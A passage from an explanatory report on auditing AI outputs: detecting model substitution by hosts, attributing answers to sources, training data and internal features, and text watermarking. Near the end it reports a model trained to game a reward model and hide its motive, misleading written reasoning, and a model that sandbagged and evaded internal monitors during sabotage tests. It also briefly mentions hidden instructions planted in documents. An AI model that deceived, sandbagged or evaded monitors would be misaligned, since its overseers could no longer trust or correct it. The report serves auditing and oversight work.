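Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on three models, using 2,000 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, the table shows the smallest tested number of output tokens at which a method's AUC exceeded 0.999. AUC is the chance that a dishonest sample scores as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

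| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 100 | Not reached with 16 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 300 | 2 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | 10,000 | 16 |
| Temperature (randomness setting) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 | Not reached with 16 |

These figures slightly overstate detection performance. If the checker accepts false alarms in at most 1% of cases, 300 tokens are no longer quite enough to detect the 4-bit model, although 1,000 are. Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because the honest runs came from different processors and varied among themselves. When host and checker used the same hardware and software, it detected the change with a few thousand tokens.

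A hundred-token answer like the applicant's is too short for Token-DiFR to show that the host had rounded the weights. An auditor would have to pool it with other people's answers and could judge only the batch as a whole. With Activation-DiFR, the auditor could assess her answer alone, provided the office had saved the fingerprints when the answer was produced. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

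Either way, the checker needs a copy of the model's weights and the full input, including the system prompt and retrieved passages. Anyone can obtain the weights of an open model such as Llama, but only the company and those it trusts can run the check on a closed model such as Claude.

A simpler version already works on open models. At a temperature of zero the software adds no noise, so the checker needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to audit five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A large divergence therefore shows that a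 host is running something different, which may or may not be worse. A dishonest host could also pass the check by running the proper model only when customers set the temperature to zero.

### Commitments and random audits

A company that keeps its weights secret could run the check itself and prove that it did so honestly. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The company first publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model, which commits it to those weights. With every answer, it sends the customer a commitment to the scores that the model computed at each step. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer until he receives an answer, then reveals who he is and demands a proof.

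The company then runs the committed model over the same text, forcing it to make the same choices. The company must prove how far the new scores are from those it committed to at the time. The auditor sees only the distances, so the weights stay secret. With Llama 3 70B, the two sets of probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the host was honest. The share rose to 1.7% when the host used 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model.

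Proofs are slow, so the auditor requests them for a random few answers. Suppose a company serves 1% of requests dishonestly and an audit always recognises a dishonest answer. The chance that one random audit finds nothing is 0.99, and the chance that 300 audits all find nothing is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

So 300 audits have about a 95% chance of catching at least one dishonest answer. That chance is the same whether the company answers a million questions a day or a billion, which makes the method practical.

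Real audits recognise far fewer dishonest answers. With thresholds strict enough to make false alarms very rare, Guo and colleagues caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, depending on the models and questions, but only 1.3–10.3% of answers computed in 8-bit arithmetic. If 1% of answers are computed in 8-bit arithmetic, an auditor needs roughly 2,900 to 23,000 audits for the same 95% chance. Guo and colleagues' own example needs about 3,000 because it assumes that a company cheats on 10% of requests and that audits recognise 1% of the dishonest answers they check. They saw no false alarms in a few thousand honest requests and used a statistical model of rare events to estimate that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000.

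The assumption about 10% makes sense for a company that wants to save money, since cheating on a handful of requests would save almost nothing. It does not fit a benefits office where someone has tampered with the answers given to one small group. If one answer in 100,000 is affected, 300 perfect audits have about a 0.3% chance of finding an affected answer. The applicant would do better to request a proof for her own answer, using the commitment she received with it. However, the design lets the company delete the underlying data after a set period, so the data might be gone after four months.

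The system slowed an honest company's models by 1% or less. The prototype produces its proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary Intel processor, so its auditor still has to trust Intel, although Guo and colleagues present the system as working without trusted hardware. It does avoid the need for special graphics processors. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original computation.

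### Tests for people who see only the answers

The applicant's adviser may get no help from the office or its supplier. If the model's weights are public, he can still compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, is a statistical way to do this. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the tester sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, then counts the positions where each pair of answers has the same token. If the models are identical, two answers from different sources should be as alike, on average, as two from the same source.

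For example, if pairs from the service share 12 tokens on average, pairs from the trusted copy also share 12, and mixed pairs share only 9, the test statistic is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

To find out whether 6 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups a thousand times and recalculates the number after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, he concludes that the models differ.

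Cai and colleagues tried this test on models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits. With smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the rounded version. It did better with 70-billion-parameter models, but when the host used the rounded model for only 20% of answers and the genuine one for the rest, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host.

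A host can defeat other tests more simply:

- It can recognise questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model.
- It can conceal the temperature, so that a poor benchmark score might be due to the settings.
- It can tell the model in its system prompt to claim another identity, which defeats the question "Who are you?"

Outsiders often can't detect when a model has been replaced by a version with rounded weights. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Classifiers that can usually tell one company's model from another's by style did no better than chance at telling a model from its rounded version.

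The rank-based uniformity test is harder for the service to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the service and many, typically 100, from the trusted copy. They score each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its tokens appear, then rank the service's answer against the others. If it scores higher than 63 of the 100, its rank is 0.63. Over many prompts, an honest service should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a different model will produce too many ranks in some part of that range.

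The test sends ordinary questions, each only once, so a host would find the test hard to recognise. When Zhu and colleagues mixed answers from a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B with the original model's answers, the test detected the substitution more reliably than model equality testing did. Karvonen and colleagues report that the test could not reliably distinguish models with milder, 8-bit rounding from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR could do so within a few thousand tokens.

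Some services also return the probability of each token, which gives a tester much more evidence. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI offered probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic offered none. A host can withdraw this information at any time. For a closed model, the tester also has no trusted copy for comparison. Comparing today's answers with saved ones might show that something had changed, but not which model was running at either time.

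### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A supplier willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence through attestation, in which hardware reports what it has loaded, or through a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows mathematically that a model the supplier has cryptographically committed to produced a given output from a given input, without revealing anything else about the weights. The checker must trust the proof system and the software that implements it, but not the supplier, its staff or the maker of its processors.

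Producing these proofs is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes 2,646 seconds per token to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B. An earlier system, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds to prepare a commitment for the 13-billion-parameter version and another 803 seconds for each step of inference. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to produce one, which seems more likely because designers of these systems aim to make checking fast. At 803 seconds per token, proving the applicant's hundred-token answer would take about 22 hours. Most such systems also require whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on the processors that companies use for AI.

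Attestation adds far less overhead. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without its protected mode. Protection reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. Guo and colleagues cite roughly 20% from another study of the same processor. They also note that only certain Nvidia processors offer this protection, so a company that runs its models on other chips might have to rebuild much of its infrastructure.

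This approach uses fewer resources, but the checker has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the processor's isolation must withstand attackers who measure timing or power use to infer what it is doing. Some companies already offer such services. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft's Azure runs a language model inside an Intel protected environment and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt.

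### Auditing a funding decision without seeing the model

The grant-evaluation design shows how a public body could use attestation when it has a reason to keep its scoring method secret. If applicants for research money knew exactly how the model scored proposals, they could tailor their proposals to the model instead of doing better science. Yet a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the model and scoring rules it announced.

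Before the competition opens, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. It publishes the list in a public log so that it cannot quietly change what counts as approved later. When the protected environment starts, its attestation includes a fresh random number from the checker, which prevents the agency from reusing an old attestation. The environment also creates a signing key that never leaves it. After the model scores a proposal, the environment uses this key to sign the output together with the hashes that an appeal board needs.

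The bundle holds one hash of the original proposal and one of the cleaned text, because software outside the protected environment cleans each document before the model reads it. The software removes hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, and records what it found. It could also remove something that mattered, so an appeal board can repeat the cleaning on the original file and use the hashes to check whether it gets the same text.

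In the benefits case, this would catch an office that dropped the second page of an applicant's letter before passing the letter to the model. The argument for secrecy is weaker there because eligibility rules are public law and applicants ought to know them. A benefits office could publish its prompt and keep only the supplier's weights confidential.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a design that has no working prototype and advises agencies to measure the costs on their own systems. The design also depends on who controls the list of approved hashes, because an agency that maintains its own list can approve a bad prompt and then prove that it used the approved one. The paper recommends giving the list to an independent custodian, such as a regulator or a standards body.

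## Can an answer be traced to its sources and to the model's internal computation?

An auditor may establish that the named model generated the message telling the applicant she was ineligible, and still not know why. The cause might be the guidance pages that the office's search supplied, text from the model's training, or how the model combined the two. Researchers use separate methods to investigate each possibility, and these methods vary widely in cost and reliability.

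### Which supplied documents changed the answer?

Many assistants attach a citation to each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on systems that search for documents before answering, calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and the model relied on the document to produce it. If the model learned a wrong rule in training and then cited a page that happened to agree, the assistant would keep giving the wrong answer even after someone corrected the page.

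*ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence, scores citations and influence separately. It scores citations by comparing the cited titles with a list of the documents that contain the evidence. It scores influence by removing each document to see whether the answer or its citations change, a method called ablation.

Suppose the search supplied four passages, and with all four in its input the model gave the answer "You are ineligible" a log-probability of −2. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so the probability was e⁻², or about 13.5%. The investigator deletes one passage, about a different allowance that excludes people who receive other benefits, and has the model score the same words again. The log-probability falls to −6, which is a probability of about 0.25%. The ratio is

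e⁻² / e⁻⁶ = e⁴ ≈ 55,

so the answer is about 55 times less likely without that passage. If deleting any of the others makes little difference, the investigator should find out why the search returned a page about the wrong allowance.

When two passages state the same exclusion, deleting one may have little effect because the model still has the other. Deleting either one might lower the log-probability only to −2.1, reducing the probability by a factor of about 1.1, while deleting both lowers the log-probability to −6. ContextCite, a 2024 method, deals with this by deleting random combinations of passages and fitting a simple formula that estimates each passage's contribution.

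Deletion is much worse at showing whether the model took a claim from a passage or from memory, since a passage can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tell the two apart by changing a value instead of deleting it. If the passages and the answer both date an event to 2016, they change the year to 2029 throughout the passages and ask again. The model used the passages if it now answers 2029, and its memory if it still answers 2016.

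They tried this on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 factual questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, but Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, a rate similar to that for claims from the passages. The shares depend on how far the false value is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years instead of 18 to 40, the share for the largest Qwen model fell to 8.5%.

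Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims a model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but their experiment also exposed a weakness in the checkers. The researchers had edited the passages, so none of one model's 35 claims from memory matched the value in the passage it cited. The checker still gave those claims higher support scores, on average, than the claims that came from the passages.

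Deleting passages one at a time gave AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged about 0.79. Even so, at most 45% of the claims the detector flagged came from memory, because it mostly measured what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them.

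In the applicant's case, the investigator could skip the detector and make the substitution himself. He would change "cannot claim" to "can claim" in the suspect passage and repeat the question several times. If the assistant then says she is eligible, its answer depended on that passage. If it still says she is ineligible, the model is probably relying on memory or on another passage. This test requires no access to the weights, so it works on a rented model.

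He has to edit page titles as well, because Abbas and colleagues at first left the true values in titles and got rates about twice as high. They tested only numbers, mostly dates. Larger models may complicate the method, since in about a quarter of cases the 14-billion-parameter model output both the edited value and the true one, with a note that the source looked wrong.

### Which training data shaped the answer?

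If the wrong rule came from the model's memory, the investigator may want to know where the model learned it. The quickest method is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose full training data are public. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the software looks up where that piece would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. It repeats this starting from each token in the answer, keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

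A matching document may have had no effect on the answer. The words "because you already receive another benefit" might appear in a forum post about a different allowance and in fifty copies of one leaflet, but the model might have produced them without any of these. It may instead have learned the false rule from a page that worded it differently, which an exact search would miss. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

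Exact matching can easily lose the source of program code when names in the code change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which researchers renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it trailed the paper's own method by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name splits a long match into short fragments that many documents share. Paraphrasing a guidance page would probably have a similar effect.

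Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how the answer's probability would have changed if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so the method works from the finished model:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient for training document z, a list of how strongly the document pushes each weight and in which direction. The gradient for the disputed answer is g(q), and H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves as the weights change. The simplest version leaves H out. In a model with only two weights, an answer with gradient (1, 2) and a document with gradient (2, 1) would then score

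1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4,

which suggests that learning from the document made the answer more likely. A document with gradient (2, −1) would score zero. Real models have so many weights that researchers can only approximate H. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true. And because it considers one document at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a hundred similar pages.

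Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these estimates pick out the right data. They trained small GPT-2-type models on a full corpus, then trained them again without the sentences that carried certain facts or grammatical patterns. They then checked whether the estimates ranked those sentences highly. The estimates did well on some grammatical patterns. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked results contained the pattern.

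Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both names. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results from one method mentioned only one. An investigator looking for the source of the applicant's false rule might similarly get a list of pages that mention the allowance but not other benefits.

Removing the supporting sentences only modestly reduced accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drop was small partly because the filtered model correctly answered some questions that the full model had got wrong. These models are tiny by current standards, but results from larger ones are not much more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential documents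 in only 30–55% of cases.

The surest way to check whether suspected documents influenced an answer is to retrain the model without them, which takes a lot of computing even in research. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to validate its estimates this way. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim about the data and ignore negative results from other methods. To prevent this in a dispute, the office and its supplier should agree on the methods before either sees a result.

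### Which internal steps produced the answer?

A list of influential documents doesn't show what the model did with the applicant's question. The activations contain that information, but they are very hard to read because a single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons with features, units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using these features. Their largest replacement network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features.

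An attribution graph shows how these features contributed to one word of one answer. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They run the prompt through the model and record which features are active.
2. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's real activations, so that the corrected network gives exactly the same output.
3. They fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their values from the real run.
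4. They calculate each connection by multiplying the activation of the source feature by the weight that links it to the target.
5. They remove the nodes and connections that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of the contributions from its incoming connections. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that sum.

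Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered Austin, and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement network, the researchers tested the path through Texas in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered Sacramento. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph.

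Such interventions support particular paths but leave much of the computation unexplained. The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of about 22%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement network without error nodes chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. Across pairs of features, the influence that the graphs predicted correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching a feature off. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared an intervention's effects on the two networks, the differences grew significantly over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

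Fixed attention is a serious limitation for an assistant that answers from retrieved passages. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed that features marking the correct option led to "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right date. A graph of the applicant's answer might similarly lead back to the word "cannot" in a passage without showing why the model applied that sentence to her. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

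The graphs also leave out inactive features unless the researcher adds them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features make the model more likely to decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If similar suppression led the office's assistant to answer confidently when it should have admitted uncertainty, the suppressed feature might be the most important one and yet be missing from the graph.

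Outsiders can now make these graphs for some open models, using software that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers have also extended the approach to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that a graph took an average of 46 minutes for one image model and 23 minutes for another on a single Nvidia A100 processor. These times would differ for a text model, and they don't include the hours a specialist may spend interpreting the result. Across three models, the median correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of switching features off ranged from 0.57 to 0.69.

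### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where this written reasoning was misleading. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the hint, the written reasoning arrived at the new number. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model got the right answer whatever the hint.

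The applicant could have unintentionally given such a hint by writing "I suppose I can't claim because I already get another benefit?" The model might then have produced plausible reasoning that led to her assumption. Lindsey and colleagues designed their example with a clear idea of what they would find, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system and to conceal that it did so. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One sign of the behavior was adding an unrequested verse to a poem, and suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of that from about 48% to 12%. The model concealed its motive when asked, so its own explanations would not have revealed what the features did.

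Reasoning has also become harder to monitor in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

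These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The tests also have limited relevance to an honest mistake about an allowance, which the model would have no reason to hide. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. An investigator can use the model's stored reasoning from the applicant's case to decide which passage to test first, but should not accept that reasoning as an explanation until the test result supports it.

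### What to store and what to compute later

Most of these traces can be produced after a complaint, provided the office has kept the input and passages and someone has kept the exact weights. Written reasoning should be saved when it is generated, because a rerun may produce different text. Computing deletion scores for every answer is also worth considering. A model often processes finished text several times faster than it generates it, so testing each of four passages would take roughly as much computing as writing the answer did. Before anyone complained, an auditor could use scores from thousands of answers to find a misleading page that was causing many refusals.

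| Trace | When to produce it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and written reasoning | With every answer | Storage, and a supplier that discloses the reasoning |
| Passage deletion scores | With every answer if affordable, otherwise after a complaint | The saved passages and the model's token probabilities |
| Changed-value test | After a complaint | The saved passages and repeated runs of the same model |
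| Training-text matches | After a complaint, or on demand if the developer runs an index | The complete training data |
| Influence estimates | When the same error keeps recurring | The weights, the training data and a lot of computing |
| Attribution graph | For a serious case that simpler tests have not explained | The weights, trained replacement features and a specialist |

An office that rents a closed model cannot itself match outputs to training text, estimate influence or build attribution graphs. Its contract would have to require the supplier to do this work and to keep old weights for as long as applicants can bring a challenge. Investigators would also need those old weights to compare two versions of the model.

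## How can AI-generated content be recognised after it leaves the system?

The office's records stay on its servers, and the applicant has only a copy of the answer. She may have pasted the text into an email to her adviser, or saved an eligibility letter that the assistant produced as an image. If the office deletes its record or denies that its assistant wrote the answer, that copy may be the only evidence left. AI companies now mark much of their output so that software can recognise it later. They attach signed metadata to files and hide a statistical signal, called a watermark, in text, images or audio.

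### Signed metadata in a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open standard for signed metadata. Companies call metadata in this format Content Credentials. The software that creates a file adds a block of data called a manifest, which for the applicant's letter would hold:

- assertions, which are statements such as "an AI system created this image", along with a hash of the image;
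- a claim, which lists the hash of every assertion;
- a digital signature on the claim, with a certificate that identifies the signer.

The signer is normally the company that makes the software, not the person using it. The manifest includes the image's hash, so moving the manifest to a different letter creates a detectable mismatch.

Editing the image also changes its hash, so an editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest. If the adviser crops the letter, the program records the crop, hashes the cropped image, and lists the original as an "ingredient" with a hash of the first manifest. It then signs the new claim and stores both manifests in the file. This links the versions much as the office's hash chain links log entries, except that this chain travels with the file.

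Someone who receives the cropped letter can open it in a program that reads Content Credentials. The program checks the newest signature, confirms that the certificate traces back to a trusted authority, and recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the image. It then follows the link to the first manifest and checks that signature too. The file no longer contains the uncropped image, so the program cannot recompute that image's hash and relies on the editing program for that step. Passing every check shows only who signed the statements, not whether they are true.

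The manifest is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. Removal leaves no trace because the signature, hashes and links that could have exposed it are all stored in the manifest. The image is then identical to one that never had credentials, so OpenAI's public verification tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal.

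Text pasted into an email has nowhere to carry a manifest at all, so any mark has to be in the words.

### Green and red words

A language model often has several equally good ways to continue a sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice between them normally depends on a random number. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence such choices, leaving a pattern that someone with the key can find.

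Much of today's research builds on the green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a number, δ, to the score of every green token. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains that δ controls the strength of the watermark. A larger δ produces more green tokens but distorts the model's original token probabilities more.

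The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. If half of 200 tokens should be green by chance and the detector finds 130, then

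z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score this high. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

A watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. When 65% of tokens are green, a 100-token answer scores 3.0, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 740, while an 800-token letter scores 8.5.

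The method can also change the meaning of the model's output, which a benefits office could hardly accept. In the earlier example, the model gave "can" a score of 2.44 and "cannot" a score of 0, so "cannot" had a probability of 8%. With δ set to 2, if "cannot" happens to be green and "can" red, the gap between their scores shrinks to 0.44 and the probability of "cannot" rises to 39%.

### SynthID's tournament

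Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids most of this problem. The key replaces the source of randomness and, averaged over many contexts, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and traces the general approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A small one with four entrants might run like this:

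1. The software draws four candidates according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed: "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "cloudy".
2. The key and the last few tokens give each word a pseudo-random 0 or 1 for each round.
3. In the first round, "overcast" has a 1 and beats "grey", which has a 0. The other "grey" ties with "cloudy" and wins a coin toss.
4. In the second round the words have new values, "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, and the model writes "grey".

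The detector recomputes the values for every word in a text and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, while watermarked text averages higher because a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0.

A single round between two candidates shows why the probabilities survive. Both draws are "cannot" in 0.08² = 0.64% of cases. The draws differ in 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.72% of cases, and over many contexts "cannot" wins half of those. Its total chance is

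0.64% + 7.36% = 8%,

exactly what it was before. In any one context, though, the key leans one way. If it favours "cannot", the chance is about 15%, and if it favours "can", the chance is below 1%. An investigator who reruns the applicant's question a hundred times with the same key would then see about 15 errors, or one or none, instead of eight. So the office's record should show whether the watermark was on.

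By the same arithmetic, both draws are the same word in about 85% of cases, and the round leaves no signal. The watermark also can't leave a signal when only one continuation is correct, as in Anthropic's example of a sentence that must continue "Principia Mathematica". A benefits letter full of payment rates and fixed legal terms will therefore carry a weaker mark than a chatty email of the same length. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) also notes that SynthID's distortion-free mode, which preserves the probabilities, is harder to detect.

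Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. According to Anthropic, the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence about quality in general, but a thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether an answer about eligibility was right.

### Short answers, edits and false alarms

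OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026) explains that the software uses a key to sort candidate words into groups, and prepares several sets of probabilities, each favouring different groups. The key also determines which set the software uses to choose a group and then a word. OpenAI designed the sets to preserve the model's original probabilities.

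OpenAI tested textGrain on English text, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. The table combines figures from ASCII.jp and *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in New University, a student newspaper at the University of California, Irvine.

| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens on psychology | About 80% |
| 400 tokens on psychology | About 95% |
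| Separate editing test, no changes | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words swapped for synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% of words swapped | 17% |

Replacing a quarter of the words weakens detection so much because each replacement also affects how the detector reads the words after it. In the green-list method, the detector can rebuild the right list only if the preceding token is unchanged. If a quarter of tokens are replaced at random, a token and its predecessor both remain unchanged in 0.75² ≈ 56% of cases, and the score of 4.2 falls to about 2.4. If the list depends on the four preceding tokens, all five remain unchanged in only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of cases, and the score falls to about 1.0. However, *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* points out that using more preceding tokens hides the pattern better.

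Watermark detection in short answers is improving slowly. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that was detected in 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than its predecessor, with one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts. It performed about as well as textGrain, but was detected in 22 percentage points more 200-token answers when the service used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Many companies use speculative decoding to save time, so a watermark that it weakens may perform worse in service than in the laboratory.

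With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the texts are marked. Suppose an office runs 1,000 appeal letters of 200 tokens each through a detector like OpenAI's. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of them, the detector finds about 80 and wrongly flags about 9 of the rest, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. If ChatGPT wrote only 10, the detector finds about 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half the flags are wrong.

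Even a correct detection is easy to misread. An applicant who writes her appeal in Romanian and asks Claude to translate it will submit a letter with a full watermark because, as Anthropic explains, Claude chooses every word of a translation. An official who took the watermark as a sign that she had invented her story would be penalising her for her English. New University cites a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors that judge style flagged more than half of essays by non-native English speakers. Watermark detection doesn't judge style, but it could also harm non-native speakers when they use AI to translate their own writing.

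Simon Cole, a criminologist at Irvine who studies forensic science, told New University that courts should demand independent evidence of a detector's accuracy. He also worried that people accused based on a watermark may have no access to the detector, and he expects companies to cite trade secrets to refuse requests for its algorithm.

### Erasing a mark and forging one

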